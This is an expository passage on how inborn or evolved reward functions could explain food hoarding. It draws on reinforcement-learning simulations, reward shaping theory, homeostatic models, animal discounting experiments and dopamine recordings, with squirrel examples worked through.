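The Boxes experiment used the same kind of grid, with boxes in two corners. A closed box held food. When the agent opened it, the box stayed half-open for one step, during which the agent could eat the food before it escaped. An open box closed with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Each meal added one to fitness. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, which could depend on hunger and on the state of the two boxes.

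In one condition the boxes held food throughout a life of 10,000 steps. In the other, life lasted 20,000 steps and the boxes were empty for the first half, so nothing could raise an agent's fitness until step 10,000. Singh and colleagues give the best reward function for each condition:

| State of the agent and the boxes | Food throughout life | Food only in the second half |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both boxes open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
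| Satiated, one open, one closed | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open, one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open, one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

In the second condition, a hungry agent receives −0.01 for a half-open box and −0.05 on every other hungry step. Although negative, the −0.01 acts as a reward because the agent's choices depend on the difference between the two values. Opening a box is therefore worth 0.04 more than not opening one, whether or not there is food inside.

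Agents with this function spent the first half of their lives running between the boxes and opening them. When food appeared, they began eating at nearly their full rate. The best fitness-based function gave a reward of 0.5 for satiation and −0.01 otherwise. Agents with that function had to learn after step 10,000 that boxes could feed them, so their rate of eating rose only gradually. They also tended to wait beside one box until it closed, while agents with the best function overall ate from both. Using both boxes was more efficient because an open box took ten steps to close on average, and walking to the other box usually took fewer.

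As with thirst, the reward could be too strong. Some functions led agents to keep both boxes open even more often, but those agents did not take the time to eat.

### Learning before plenty and storing before want

The agents in the second Boxes condition opened boxes because it was immediately rewarding, and it was rewarding because agents with that reward ate more over a whole life. Opening boxes prepared them for a time when boxes would contain food, which they had no way to learn from their own lives or to imagine. Even if they had known, their discount factor of 0.99 would have given a meal 10,000 steps away almost no weight. This is good evidence that an inborn reward can produce useful preparation without foresight.

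The experiment is weaker evidence about hoarding, because the agents learned a skill before food became plentiful, whereas a squirrel stores food before it becomes scarce. The agents had nothing to eat in the first half of their lives, so they lost no meals by playing with boxes. They also stored nothing, because food escaped from any box left open, and they carried only knowledge into the second half. A squirrel burying an acorn in October could eat it instead, so burying has to be more rewarding than eating at that moment. That has to change by January, or the squirrel will keep burying nuts when it should be digging them up.

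Hungry-Thirsty is closer to hoarding in this respect, since drinking takes time away from eating. A reward for burying would probably also be useful only within a limited range. If it were too small, the squirrel would starve in winter, and if it were too large, the squirrel would bury acorns it needed to eat in autumn.

The reward for opening boxes also has to last. Engineers often add "shaping rewards" to speed up a program's learning without changing which behaviour is best. These have the same effect as starting the program with better estimates of value, which experience gradually overwrites. Singh and colleagues point out that this advantage might wear off before the food arrived. Similarly, a squirrel born with a high estimate of the value of burying nuts would lower it if burying brought no food for several weeks. An inborn reward for burying would not fade this way, because the squirrel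 would get it again with every nut it buried.

Planning doesn't remove the need for such rewards. In another experiment by Singh and colleagues, a simulated bird lived among three dead-end corridors, one of which had a worm at the end. After each meal, a new worm appeared at the end of one of the other two corridors, where the bird couldn't see it without going there. The bird learned a model of its world and planned with it at every step. But the model didn't account for where the bird had recently been, so it predicted worms in places where the bird had found them before. When rewarded only for eating, the bird usually got stuck and ate about one worm in 10,000 steps. A bird that moved at random ate about 61. With the best reward function, the bird ate about 409. That function gave far more weight to doing something the bird had not done recently than to eating.

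Sutton and Barto's textbook advises designers to use reward to tell a robot what to achieve, not how to achieve it. The best reward functions in all three experiments break this rule because they depend on thirst, half-open boxes and untried moves, which matter only as means to a meal. Singh and colleagues still consider the rule good advice for human designers, who often find that a program collects the reward for a subgoal and never reaches the goal. They found their own functions through an extensive search that judged candidates by fitness.

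They also conclude that doing something for its own sake differs only in degree from doing it for a result. Sex is more directly related to evolutionary success than childhood play is, but both are only predictors of it. Burying a nut would come somewhere between the two.

### Can inheritance and mutation find good rewards?

Singh and colleagues chose which features the reward functions could reward and tested every function on a list. Natural selection has no such list and depends on random changes in competing animals. It can make burying rewarding only if the animal's reward system can detect that a nut has been buried. The framework defines a good reward function but doesn't show that natural selection would produce one.

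David Ackley and Michael Littman had already simulated the process in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution* (1991). Their agents lived among plants, carnivores, walls and trees that offered shelter, and each inherited two small neural networks. The evaluation network turned what the agent sensed into a number for how good its situation was, and never changed during the agent's life. The action network chose the agent's movements and learned from the evaluations. If the evaluation rose after a move, the agent became more likely to repeat that move in a similar situation, and if it fell, less likely. Singh and colleagues regard this as the evolution of secondary rather than primary reward, because the agents learned from changes in an inherited estimate of how good their situation was.

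In Ackley and Littman's experiments, populations that combined evolution with learning outlived populations with only one of the two. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) summarises two other effects they saw in runs of more than three million steps. In the Baldwin effect, a behaviour that agents once had to learn became innate. Early agents learned to approach plants because their evaluation networks rated plants as good, and later agents were born approaching them. In shielding, a good inborn action network protected a bad evaluation network from selection, because an agent that already behaves well gains little from learning.

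These effects suggest that an evolved reward can be temporary. Ancestral squirrels might have learned to bury nuts because they found it rewarding. Selection could then have made the behaviour innate, after which the reward could have decayed harmlessly. A fixed burying response in today's squirrels is therefore not evidence against an earlier role for reward.

Ackley and Littman reported no statistical tests and left out details such as the learning rates, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt the simulation. They ran 4,000 trials of each type of agent for up to 2,000 steps. Populations with both evolution and learning lasted 1,075 steps on average, those with learning alone 1,015, those that moved at random 864, and those with evolution alone 837. Two thousand steps give selection little time to work, so these trials are a poor test of its long-run effects, but they do show that learning helps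 at once. How agents chose their actions also mattered a great deal. When short lists of if-then rules replaced the neural networks, populations with learning alone lasted 1,149 steps.

Ackley and Littman's evaluation network had a fairly easy task. Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that its inputs were the agent's health and energy, which determined which agents died and which reproduced. They wanted to know whether a useful evaluation could evolve from less obvious information. They also explain why some part of the evaluation has to be innate. If learning changes an animal's behaviour, the animal needs a standard for judging whether the change is an improvement. It might have learned that standard too, but only by using another, so the series has to end with one it was born with.

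The simulated agents acted in abstract worlds with sixteen states and four actions. In the easiest world, the agent sees four binary digits, and each action flips one of them. Having exactly two 1s raises fitness, three or four lowers it, and zero or one has no effect. The agents did not know this rule, but in some simulations they evolved evaluations accurate enough to guide learning. These evaluations also tended to be systematically distorted, often in ways that made the agents behave better than accurate evaluations would have. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that the best reward need not be a copy of fitness.

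*Learning benefits evolution if sex gives pleasure* (Griffioen, Smit and Eiben, 2008) uses a simulation to show what can happen when inborn rewards leave out reproduction. Its agents ate plants, some of which were poisonous, and could choose when to mate. When two agents mated, each gave a third of its energy to the child. When the reward was the change in an agent's own energy, agents learned not to mate. They reproduced about once every 3,000 steps, while their average age was about 1,000, and after 15,000 steps the population had almost died out.

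Griffioen and colleagues then replaced the energy lost in mating with a fixed reward, and the population survived. Even a reward of zero was enough, because every other action except eating had a negative reward. They set this reward by hand, so the experiment shows that such a reward is useful but not that it would evolve. The squirrel faces a similar problem. Burying a nut uses energy now, so an animal that learned only from today's energy would learn not to do it. Mating is the more extreme case, because the parent never gets back the energy it gives to a child, while the squirrel may get back the nut.

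### Food and movement in Kanagawa and Doya's simulation

Kanagawa and Doya (2024), in *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, let rewards evolve without any explicit measure of fitness. Their agents moved around a two-dimensional world. They gained energy by eating and used it by moving and staying alive. Agents with more energy were less likely to die and more likely to have a child, and the risk of death rose with age. A child received 40 per cent of its parent's energy and a mutated copy of its reward function, but none of what the parent had learned.

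The reward at each step was:

$$r_t = w_{\text{food}}\, n_t + 0.01\, w_{\text{act}}\, |a_t|$$

Here $n_t$ is the number of food items eaten at that step and $|a_t|$ is the force of the agent's movement. Selection could change only the two weights. A positive $w_{\text{food}}$ rewards eating, and a negative $w_{\text{act}}$ penalises movement. Both weights started close to zero and could range from −10 to 10.

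Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each. As they expected, the reward for food was positive in almost every case, and it was usually above 4. The reward for movement was slightly negative in three runs, which saves energy, and strongly positive in the other two. The positive rewards surprised Kanagawa and Doya, since agents that enjoy moving waste energy. They suggest that the enjoyment helps newborns, which have to explore before they have found any food, but becomes a disadvantage once an agent can forage. If so, a reward that changed with age might do better than a fixed one.

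In a smaller world with denser food, the reward for food stayed weak and the reward for movement showed no clear trend, apparently because agents could survive with almost any reward function. When the food moved from corner to corner, the reward for movement was mostly negative in all five runs. Selection therefore shaped rewards only where food was hard enough to get. If the same holds for burying food, a strong reward for it should evolve only in species where winter regularly kills animals without a store.

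Selection also does not necessarily produce optimal rewards for things that matter less to survival. Kanagawa and Doya added poisonous food that reduced energy, and in most runs the agents evolved a positive reward for eating it. Their reward for normal food was larger, which was enough to keep them alive.

Food in the simulation grows back at a steady rate, so there are no seasons. The agents faintly resemble a bear fattening for winter, because they carry energy over from one meal to the next and the reward for food doesn't fall as they fill up. A well-fed agent therefore keeps eating and builds up a reserve, but it never faces a lean season when it would need that reserve.

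### Moving targets and missing winters

All these studies assume that a particular reward function suits the environment. Abrantes and colleagues point out that when animals evolve together, the fitness of each depends on what the others do, so the best reward function keeps changing and selection lags behind. Suppose squirrels evolve a strong reward for burying nuts. Stealing buried nuts then yields more food, thieves become more common, and burying nuts becomes less beneficial. In a simulation, a programmer can avoid the lag by calculating how well an agent's genes are surviving and using that as its reward, but no animal receives such a signal.

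To test whether selection would make storing food rewarding, a simulation would need a lean season, food that keeps, and agents whose reward can depend on what they have stored. The simulation in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment* (Bailey, 2025) has some of these features. Its simulated animals store fat and live on it when they can't find food. They can also collect inedible fruits and process them into highly nutritious cakes. Each animal inherits its reward function from its mother. The populations gave up a behaviour that was rewarding at first but harmful, and they responded appropriately to new objects.

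However, the light that feeds the plants stays constant in all of Bailey's experiments, so there is no winter to prepare for. The mothers also adjust their reward functions based on their own experience before passing them on. This makes adaptation faster than under natural selection alone, where a mother's experience doesn't change her genes.

### The economists' version

Economists usually explain choices by a utility function, which gives each outcome a number according to how much a person wants it. Most take the function as given, but some have asked where it comes from, using the principal-agent problem as their model. In that problem, an employer (the principal) can't supervise a worker (the agent), so the employer chooses a pay scheme that makes the worker want to act in the employer's interest. *Biology and the Arguments of Utility* (2012) treats natural selection as the employer.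 Selection favours the utility function that maximises fitness, and the individual chooses the action that maximises expected utility. The best action depends on the circumstances, and selection and the individual each have only part of the information about them.

Arthur Robson asked in 2001 why natural selection would produce individuals with utility functions rather than fixed responses to each situation. One advantage is flexibility, because an animal that can rank outcomes can choose sensibly between options its ancestors never met.

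In *Information, Evolution and Utility* (2006), Larry Samuelson and Jeroen Swinkels consider what the utility function should contain. They argue, in a passage that Singh and colleagues quote, that an agent that understood the world perfectly would do best if it cared only about its expected number of descendants, but that an agent without that understanding does better if it also cares about intermediate things, such as eating and sex.

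A squirrel can illustrate the argument. Suppose that eating an acorn now is worth 1 unit of fitness, and that having it in January is worth 3. If the squirrel buries the acorn, it will get it back with a probability of 0.8, but the probability falls to 0.1 if a jay is watching. Jays watch a quarter of the time. A squirrel in its first autumn can see the jay but knows nothing about January. The genes it inherits reflect many past winters, but they can't contain information about whether a jay is watching this afternoon. Three kinds of squirrel would do as follows:

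- One that always buries gets back 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.625 of its acorns, for an average of 0.625 × 3 = 1.875 units per acorn.
- One that cares only about descendants, and sees no connection between them and buried acorns, eats every acorn and averages 1.
- One with an inborn utility of 3 for an acorn safely stored and 1 for an acorn eaten works out the risk of theft for itself. It buries when no jay is watching, because 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 is more than 1, and eats when one is, because 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 is less than 1. It averages 0.75 × 2.4 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.05.

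The inborn utility does best because it combines what selection has recorded about winters with what the squirrel can see, but it still falls short of full understanding. If a mild winter were coming and a stored acorn was worth only 1.2, burying would yield at most 0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96, so the squirrel should eat. A squirrel that understood the weather and cared only about descendants would eat, but one with a fixed utility of 3 would keep burying.

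In this example a stored acorn always has the same utility. Rayo and Becker (2007), in *Evolutionary Efficiency and Happiness*, argue that selection favours a utility that shifts with circumstances. They treat happiness as a measuring instrument for ranking actions and assume it has upper and lower limits. If an animal also can't detect small differences in its own happiness, a scale wide enough for every possible outcome will be too coarse for the choices the animal actually faces.

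Suppose a squirrel's happiness runs from 0 to 1 and it can't notice differences smaller than 0.05. It might gather anything from 0 to 100 acorns in a day, and it must choose between a wood that yields about 40 a day and one that yields about 43. If happiness is the day's total divided by 100, the two woods give 0.40 and 0.43, and the squirrel can't tell which is better. But if recent days have all brought between 30 and 50 acorns, the scale could adjust so that 30 acorns gives 0 and 50 gives 1. The woods would then give 0.50 and 0.65, and the squirrel would notice the difference.

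The scale has to move when conditions change. If a good autumn raised the daily range to between 60 and 80 acorns, a scale that stopped at 50 would give every wood the maximum. Rayo and Becker conclude that the best happiness function measures success against a benchmark that keeps adjusting to the individual's opportunities. Happiness then tends to return to its long-term average as exceptional outcomes become normal. A squirrel with such a benchmark would enjoy its first 40-acorn day more than its tenth, and would have to bury more than 40 to feel as pleased again.

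## How an immediate reward can serve a need months away

In October, a squirrel that goes by value buries a nut only if burying it is worth more than eating it. Suppose eating the nut now brings a reward of 1. If the squirrel buries it and eats it 100 days later, the reward is 10, because by then the squirrel is much hungrier. Leave aside theft and the effort of digging. With a daily discount factor of $\gamma$, the buried nut is worth $10\gamma^{100}$ in October, which is more than 1 only if $\gamma$ is above about 0.977. A small difference in patience therefore decides whether the squirrel stores anything:

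| Daily discount factor | Value in October of the buried nut | Better choice | Inborn reward for burying that would tip the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.06 | Eat | 0.94 |
| 0.97 | 0.48 | Eat | 0.52 |
| 0.98 | 1.33 | Bury | None needed |
| 0.99 | 3.66 | Bury | None needed |

The last column adds an inborn reward that the squirrel receives when it buries food. At a discount factor of 0.95, a reward of 0.95 is enough, since 0.95 + 0.06 is slightly more than 1.

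The figure of 0.94 applies only if the squirrel expects the January meal. A young squirrel that has never dug up a nut in winter does not expect it, so its inborn reward for burying has to be more than 1. With a reward that large, it will bury a nut even when a thief is certain to take it. This fault is less serious than it seems because, if the 1 and the 10 also measure the benefit to fitness, burying is the right choice whenever the chance of recovering the nut is better than one in ten.

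The inborn reward for burying nuts doesn't have to disappear in January. A hungry squirrel that digs up a nut will eat it, because eating gives a reward of 10 and burying it again gives a little over 1. This depends on hunger raising the reward for food. An animal whose appetite stayed the same all year would need some other signal to stop it burying nuts.

### The first winter

According to the table, a squirrel with a discount factor of 0.99 needs no inborn reward for burying nuts, but only if it already knows what a buried nut is worth in January. It can't have learned this by its first autumn, and learning it later would be slow. In the simplest form of temporal-difference learning, value moves back one step each time the animal lives through the sequence. If a step is a day and the sequence happens once a year, the value of the January meal would take about 100 winters to reach October.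 Faster versions pass credit back over many steps at once, but the squirrel would still have to survive at least one winter to learn from it.

A squirrel that starves because it stored no food can't learn from the mistake. A squirrel that stored none and survived a mild winter may even learn the wrong lesson, because its survival is some evidence that it didn't need a store.

Deaths from starvation change which rewards the next generation inherits. Imagine 100 young squirrels, of which 10 inherit a reward for burying that is strong enough to make them store food. Half of those 10 survive the winter, but only a tenth of the other 90 do. In spring there are 5 squirrels with the reward and 9 without it, so its share has risen from 10 to 36 per cent. If the survivors breed equally well and their young inherit the reward, its share reaches about 74 per cent after the second winter and 93 per cent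 after the third. Starvation has made the reward more common in the population, although no squirrel in this example has learned anything about starvation.

### Rewards for planners that can't look far enough ahead

An experienced squirrel could know that buried nuts are useful in winter and still fail to use that knowledge, because planning takes computation and any real planner must limit how far ahead it looks. If the squirrel considers only the next 20 days, a meal 100 days away doesn't enter its calculation, whatever its discount factor.

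Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, measured how much a well-chosen reward can help a planner of this kind. They returned to the simulated bird that hunts for worms in three dead-end corridors, but let it see the worm from anywhere. The bird planned a fixed number of moves ahead, from none to nine, and eight moves were always enough to reach a worm. The designer's goal was for the bird to eat as many worms as possible. Some birds received a reward only for eating. For the others, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best mixture of that reward and a reward for novelty, equal to

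$$1 - \frac{1}{c}$$

where $c$ is the number of steps since the bird last took the same action in the same place. Repeating an action immediately earns 0, and repeating it after ten steps earns 0.9.

The choice of reward made no difference when the birds had no lookahead, because they moved at random, or when they looked eight or more moves ahead, because a bird rewarded only for eating already behaved perfectly. At intermediate lookaheads, combining the eating reward with a novelty reward helped a great deal, in some cases at least as much as two extra moves of lookahead. A bird rewarded only for eating has no reason to prefer one move to another when it can't see as far as the worm, so it wanders. The novelty reward keeps it moving to new places until a worm comes within range.

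(A lookahead of zero in this experiment means that the bird ignores even its next reward. A squirrel with a discount factor of zero still responds to its next reward, so an inborn reward for burying can work on it.)

The benefit of an internal reward was much larger when the bird had unlimited lookahead but, as in Singh and colleagues' experiment, could see a worm only in its own square. With the best internal reward, the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, compared with 0.0000086 when it was rewarded only for eating. A bird that kept proper track of where the worm might be ate 0.1153 worms per step.

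Which reward helps most depends on the agent's limitations. In another maze, the direct route to the food ran through a dark room where the bird couldn't tell two squares apart. When rewarded only for eating, it kept going in and coming out on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other side. It ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward function penalised places where the bird's model was often wrong, so the bird took the long way round and ate 0.0895. The same function also helped in a maze with a giant fan in place of the dark room. The bird ate 0.0782 worms per step there, almost as many as the 0.0806 it ate with a function tuned to that maze, and more than the 0.0335 it ate when rewarded only for eating. Sorg and colleagues call this a small and preliminary illustration. If it holds more widely, an inherited reward could stay useful in surroundings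 that an animal's ancestors never met, as long as the animal has the same weakness there.

They conjecture that for many environments and many kinds of limited agent, the best agent with a reward of its own will do strictly better than the best agent with the designer's reward, and that an agent without limits gains nothing from a separate reward. Their experiments are consistent with both conjectures, but they could not search all possible agents, so they compared rewards within particular agent designs. They also expect, but have not shown, that the benefit will usually peak at some intermediate degree of limitation, as it did for lookahead.

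Selection could therefore make up for a hoarding squirrel's short horizon without lengthening it. An immediate reward for burying food helps the squirrel eat in January, in roughly the way that the novelty reward helps an agent reach a worm that is out of range.

### When an added reward leaves the best choice unchanged

Shaping rewards are meant to leave the best behaviour unchanged, but added rewards in general carry no such guarantee, as Lidayan, Dennis and Russell warn in *BAMDP Shaping* (2025). A program rewarded for meeting things it can't predict, for example, may spend its time watching a television that flips channels at random. In 1999 Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of added reward is safe in every environment of the standard type. It has the form

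$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\phi(s') - \phi(s)$$

where $s$ is the state the agent leaves, $s'$ is the state it enters and $\phi$, the potential, is a number that says how promising a state is. Engineers call this potential-based shaping.

Suppose the potential is 5 while the nut is in the ground and 0 otherwise, and the squirrel's daily discount factor is 0.95. Burying the nut then brings an extra reward of 0.95 × 5 − 0 = 4.75. Each day the nut stays buried brings 0.95 × 5 − 5 = −0.25, and digging it up brings 0 − 5 = −5. Discounted back to October, the daily penalties total −4.72 and the penalty for digging up the nut is −0.03, which together cancel the 4.75 gained by burying it.

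This happens whatever potential we choose. When we add up the extra rewards over $T$ steps, each potential except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves

$$\gamma^T\phi(s_T) - \phi(s_0)$$

In the example, both terms are zero, so a squirrel that takes everything into account still compares 1 for eating with 0.06 for storing, and eats the nut. An inborn reward of 0.95 for burying changes its choice because that reward is never deducted later.

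Whether hoarding needs a reward of this second, unsafe kind depends on how steeply the squirrel discounts. At 0.99 storing is already the better choice, and potential-based shaping would help a young squirrel discover that sooner. At 0.95 storing is the worse choice by the squirrel's own reckoning, and shaping can't make a full planner do it. An engineer would regard a reward that changed the best choice as a mistake. Selection "scores" fitness, not the squirrel's discounted total, so a change that lowers the second can still raise the first. (An added reward that isn't potential-based can also happen to leave the best choice alone. A reward of 0.5 for burying has no effect at 0.95, because it is too small.)

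If the squirrel's horizon is so short that it considers only the next step, it sees the 4.75 for burying and none of the later penalties, so it buries the nut. Sorg, Singh and Lewis examine this case in *Optimal Rewards versus Leaf-Evaluation Heuristics in Planning Agents*. They prove that potential-based shaping amounts to giving the planner an estimate of what lies beyond the last state it considers, as chess programs do when they stop searching and score the position. If a short horizon is the planner's only fault, a perfect estimate corrects it completely, and no other reward can do better.

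Planners usually have other faults. Many, for example, consider only a small random sample of possible futures, which introduces errors along the whole path, not only at its end. Potentials can't correct these errors well, because they give the same total to any two paths with the same length, start and end. An unrestricted reward can give one path a higher total, and in Sorg and colleagues' experiments such rewards could outperform even the best end-of-path estimates.

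Lidayan and colleagues have since extended the safe class to potentials that depend on everything the agent has experienced. In ordinary reinforcement learning, their guarantee holds if the potential never falls and has an upper limit. For example, a squirrel's potential might rise with each new burying place it tried, up to some maximum. That would encourage it to explore early on, but it couldn't keep a steeply discounting squirrel burying nuts every autumn.

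### Reward as relief from a bodily deficit

So far the rewards of 1 and 10 have been assumptions. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, derive such numbers from the state of the body. Each quantity that the body regulates, such as temperature or blood sugar, has an ideal level, its setpoint. The animal's drive measures how far the body is from all its setpoints together:

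$$D(H) = \Big(\sum_i |h_i^* - h_i|^{\,n}\Big)^{1/m}$$

Here $h_i$ is the current level of one quantity, $h_i^*$ is its setpoint, and $n$ and $m$ are constants. The reward for an outcome is the amount by which it reduces drive, $D(H_t) - D(H_{t+1})$.

If energy is the only quantity, setting $n = 4$ and $m = 2$ makes drive the square of the deficit. If a nut supplies one unit of energy, a slightly hungry squirrel with a deficit of 1 gets a reward of 1² − 0² = 1 for eating it, and a very hungry squirrel with a deficit of 5.5 gets 5.5² − 4.5² = 10. The same rule produces both rewards in the October example. A squirrel with no deficit would get a reward of −1, because eating the nut would take it past its setpoint.

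Keramati and Gutkin prove that, with a discount factor below 1, an animal that maximises these rewards also minimises its discounted deviation from the setpoints. They argue that this is why animals discount at all. Without discounting, the rewards cancel as the potentials did, and only the first and last states affect the total. For example, if a squirrel with no store has a drive that jumps from 0 to 25 on day 100 and returns to 0 on day 150, its undiscounted total is −25 + 25 = 0, the same as for a squirrel that was never hungry. At a daily discount factor of 0.99, the hungry spell lowers its total by 3.6. At 0.95, it lowers the total by only 0.14, which is less than the reward for eating one nut in October. Such an animal has to discount the future, but if it discounts too steeply, it won't prepare for winter.

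Within a suitable range, a reward-maximising agent can learn to act before it has any deficit. Keramati and Gutkin's main example comes from experiments in which animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, just after a distinctive cue. Their temperature fell significantly on the first day, but the fall gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the experimenters gave the cue without the ethanol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal because they had learned to warm themselves in advance.

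In a simulation of this experiment, the agent could respond to the cue by warming up or doing nothing, and the ethanol followed an hour later. Warming up first moves the body away from its setpoint, so the immediate reward is negative. But it also makes the later fall in temperature smaller, which over the next 24 hours gains more reward than was lost at the start. Through ordinary learning from reward, the agent came to prefer warming up before it got cold. Keramati and Gutkin predict that animals can learn voluntary actions in the same way, such as pressing a lever for warmth when a cue signals cold.

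Burying a nut also leaves the animal worse off now and brings relief later. But the ethanol came an hour after the cue, and the animal could learn from it every day. When the delay is 100 days and the animal meets it only once a year, the theory has the same difficulty as any other account based on learning in explaining why an animal buries nuts before its first winter.

Keramati and Gutkin consider how an animal could learn to avoid deadly states without visiting them. Their simulated agent starts knowing nothing and moves its internal state up or down by one unit at a time. A small move away from the setpoint brings a small punishment, which makes the next such move less likely. The agent therefore turns back long before it reaches a fatal extreme. One agent that started 30 units from its setpoint never went beyond 40 in a million trials. Among 100,000 agents followed for 1,500 trials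 each, the greatest deviation was 61.

This works because the agent can always turn back. A squirrel without a store is also warned gradually, as it grows a little hungrier each day in December, but by then there may be no nuts left to bury.

The theory also gives burying no primary reward, because a buried nut does nothing for the body. But Keramati and Gutkin do allow one reward that doesn't come from reducing a deficit. To explain why people and animals overeat very tasty food, they add a constant $T$ to its reward. Simulated animals with this bonus settle above their setpoint, which they treat as a disorder. An inborn reward for burying would have the same mathematical form, with $T$ added for covering a nut instead of tasting sugar.

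Even the ordinary reward for food depends partly on a prediction. In one experiment, thirsty animals learned to peck a key that put water in their mouths, but not one that sent the same amount straight to the stomach. Keramati and Gutkin infer that the brain uses taste and similar sensations to estimate how much good the food or water will do, and gives the reward before the body has absorbed anything. They suggest that some of these estimates are learned and others evolved. Hoarding would need a reward that works the same way, but with a delay of months instead of minutes.

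### Impatient choices and patient caches

When experimenters let animals choose between a small reward soon and a large one later, the animals discount delayed rewards far too steeply to prepare for winter. *Reassessing intertemporal choice* cites an estimate that the first second of delay removed 75 per cent of food's value for pigeons. It also cites a review of three experiments in which rats chose the later option 20 per cent of the time and pigeons 3 per cent, even though it gave three times as much food. In one experiment, the pigeons' impatience left them with about a third of the food they could have had.

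Animals' choices usually fit a hyperbola better than the exponential curve of standard reinforcement learning. A reward of size $A$ after a delay of $d$ is then worth

$$\frac{A}{1 + kd}$$

where a larger $k$ means less patience. Value falls quickly at first and more slowly later. Losing 75 per cent in the first second means that $k$ is 3 per second. For a squirrel with that value of $k$, a nut worth 10 in 100 days would be worth about 0.0000004 today. To break even, $k$ could be no more than 0.09 per day, so the first second of delay could remove only about a millionth of the nut's value.

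These tests may make animals look more impatient than they are. Experimenters normally add a pause after the small reward so that both kinds of trial last equally long. For example, the small option might give one pellet after 1 second followed by a 9-second pause, and the large one three pellets after 10 seconds. An animal that overlooks the pause will think the small option yields one pellet every second, when it yields one every ten. *Rats exhibit similar biases in foraging and intertemporal choice tasks* reports that animals discount less when a signal marks the pause, and that they usually come closer to the best long-term rate of food when foraging than in choice tests. Still, the tests would have to understate animals' patience enormously for them to be able to wait months rather than seconds.

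Experiments on hoarding birds test this more directly. In *No evidence of temporal preferences in caching by Western scrub-jays (Aphelocoma californica)*, Thom and Clayton (2014) gave eight jays 40 worms at a time and three trays to hide them in. The jays always got one tray back after 1 hour, another after 25 hours and the third after 49 hours. In the last three of eight trials, they still hid about as many worms in the 49-hour tray as in the 1-hour tray. In a second experiment, each bird had a single tray and 20 worms. The jays hid 5.2 worms on average when the tray came back after 7 minutes and 5.0 when it came back after 26 hours.

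A jay that discounted like the pigeons, with $k$ at 3 per second, would value a worm in the 1-hour tray about 49 times as much as one in the 49-hour tray. The results therefore count against the idea that such steep discounting governs caching, but they are compatible with mild discounting. At a daily factor of 0.95, two extra days reduce a worm's value by only 10 per cent, and an experiment with eight birds could easily miss an effect that small.

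Thom and Clayton consider three explanations. The first is that the jays prefer early recovery, but only over delays shorter than 7 minutes. Thom and Clayton think this unlikely, because scrub-jays in another experiment adjusted their caching to what they would want three and a half hours later. The second is that the jays had not learned, or could not learn, how long each tray would be away. The third is that the jays knew how long each tray would be away but did not care.

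An inborn reward for burying would produce the same indifference, since the bird gets the reward as soon as it buries the food, no matter when the tray comes back. Scrub-jays also have separate drives to eat and to cache, and they keep caching even when they never recover any food. This is hard to explain if the value of the recovered food keeps them caching. An inborn reward would explain it, but a fixed response with no reward signal would explain it just as well.

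Wild squirrels vary the effort they put into each nut, so their behaviour is not completely rigid. For *Fox Squirrels Match Food Assessment and Cache Effort to Value and Scarcity*, Delgado, Nicholas and colleagues (2014) handed hazelnuts and peanuts one at a time to 23 fox squirrels on the Berkeley campus, ten in summer and thirteen in autumn. This species typically stores food in autumn and winter and recovers it through spring, sometimes into summer. The squirrels carried hazelnuts for an average of 34 seconds before eating or burying them, and peanuts for 17. The peanuts generally contained more calories, but their soft shells probably make them spoil sooner. The squirrels' effort therefore matched how well a nut would keep more closely than its calorie content.

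They also spent twice as long on each cache in summer, when food was scarce, as in autumn (42 seconds against 21). Within a session of 15 nuts, the time they spent on each cache tended to fall. So the value of burying a nut seems to depend on the kind of nut and on how much food is around. A squirrel can sense the weight of the nut and the current shortage of food, so none of this requires it to think about winter. If anything, we might expect a squirrel guided mainly by the approach of winter to take more trouble in November than in July, although a single nut also matters less when there are plenty of others.

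### Dopamine neurons with different time horizons

Recent brain recordings help explain why animals discount along a hyperbola. In *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025) found that individual dopamine neurons in mice have different discount factors, whereas the standard theory gives the whole animal one. The mice learned that each of four smells meant water after a delay of 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or about 9.4 seconds. Some neurons responded strongly only to the smell that signalled the shortest delay, while in others the response declined gradually as the delay grew. Across the 50 neurons analysed, the discount factor averaged 0.56 per second, with a standard deviation of 0.21.

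An exponential curve fitted the responses of single neurons better than a hyperbola did, but a mixture of exponentials looks much like a hyperbola. If one neuron has a discount factor of 0.5 per second and another 0.9, their average response falls by 30 per cent over the first second of delay but by only about 10 per cent over the tenth, because by then almost all of it comes from the neuron with the factor of 0.9.

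A range of discount factors also lets a brain separate the size of a reward from its timing. With a factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 in two seconds and a reward of 2.3 in ten seconds are both worth about 0.8. With a factor of 0.5, the first is worth 0.25 and the second only 0.002. By comparing the responses of neurons with these two factors, the brain could in principle work out that the second reward is larger and further away. Masset and colleagues used the neurons' responses to the smells to reconstruct when the mice expected water, and the results closely matched the true delays.

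They also recorded neurons while mice moved along a virtual corridor towards a reward. For the 43 neurons recorded in both tasks, discount factors in one task correlated with those in the other at 0.45, so a neuron's time horizon seems to be partly a fixed property of the cell. It is still unclear how the brain combines these neurons' signals when it makes a choice. The study used the mice's licking in anticipation of water to measure discounting in behaviour, and this did not correlate with the neurons' discount factors.

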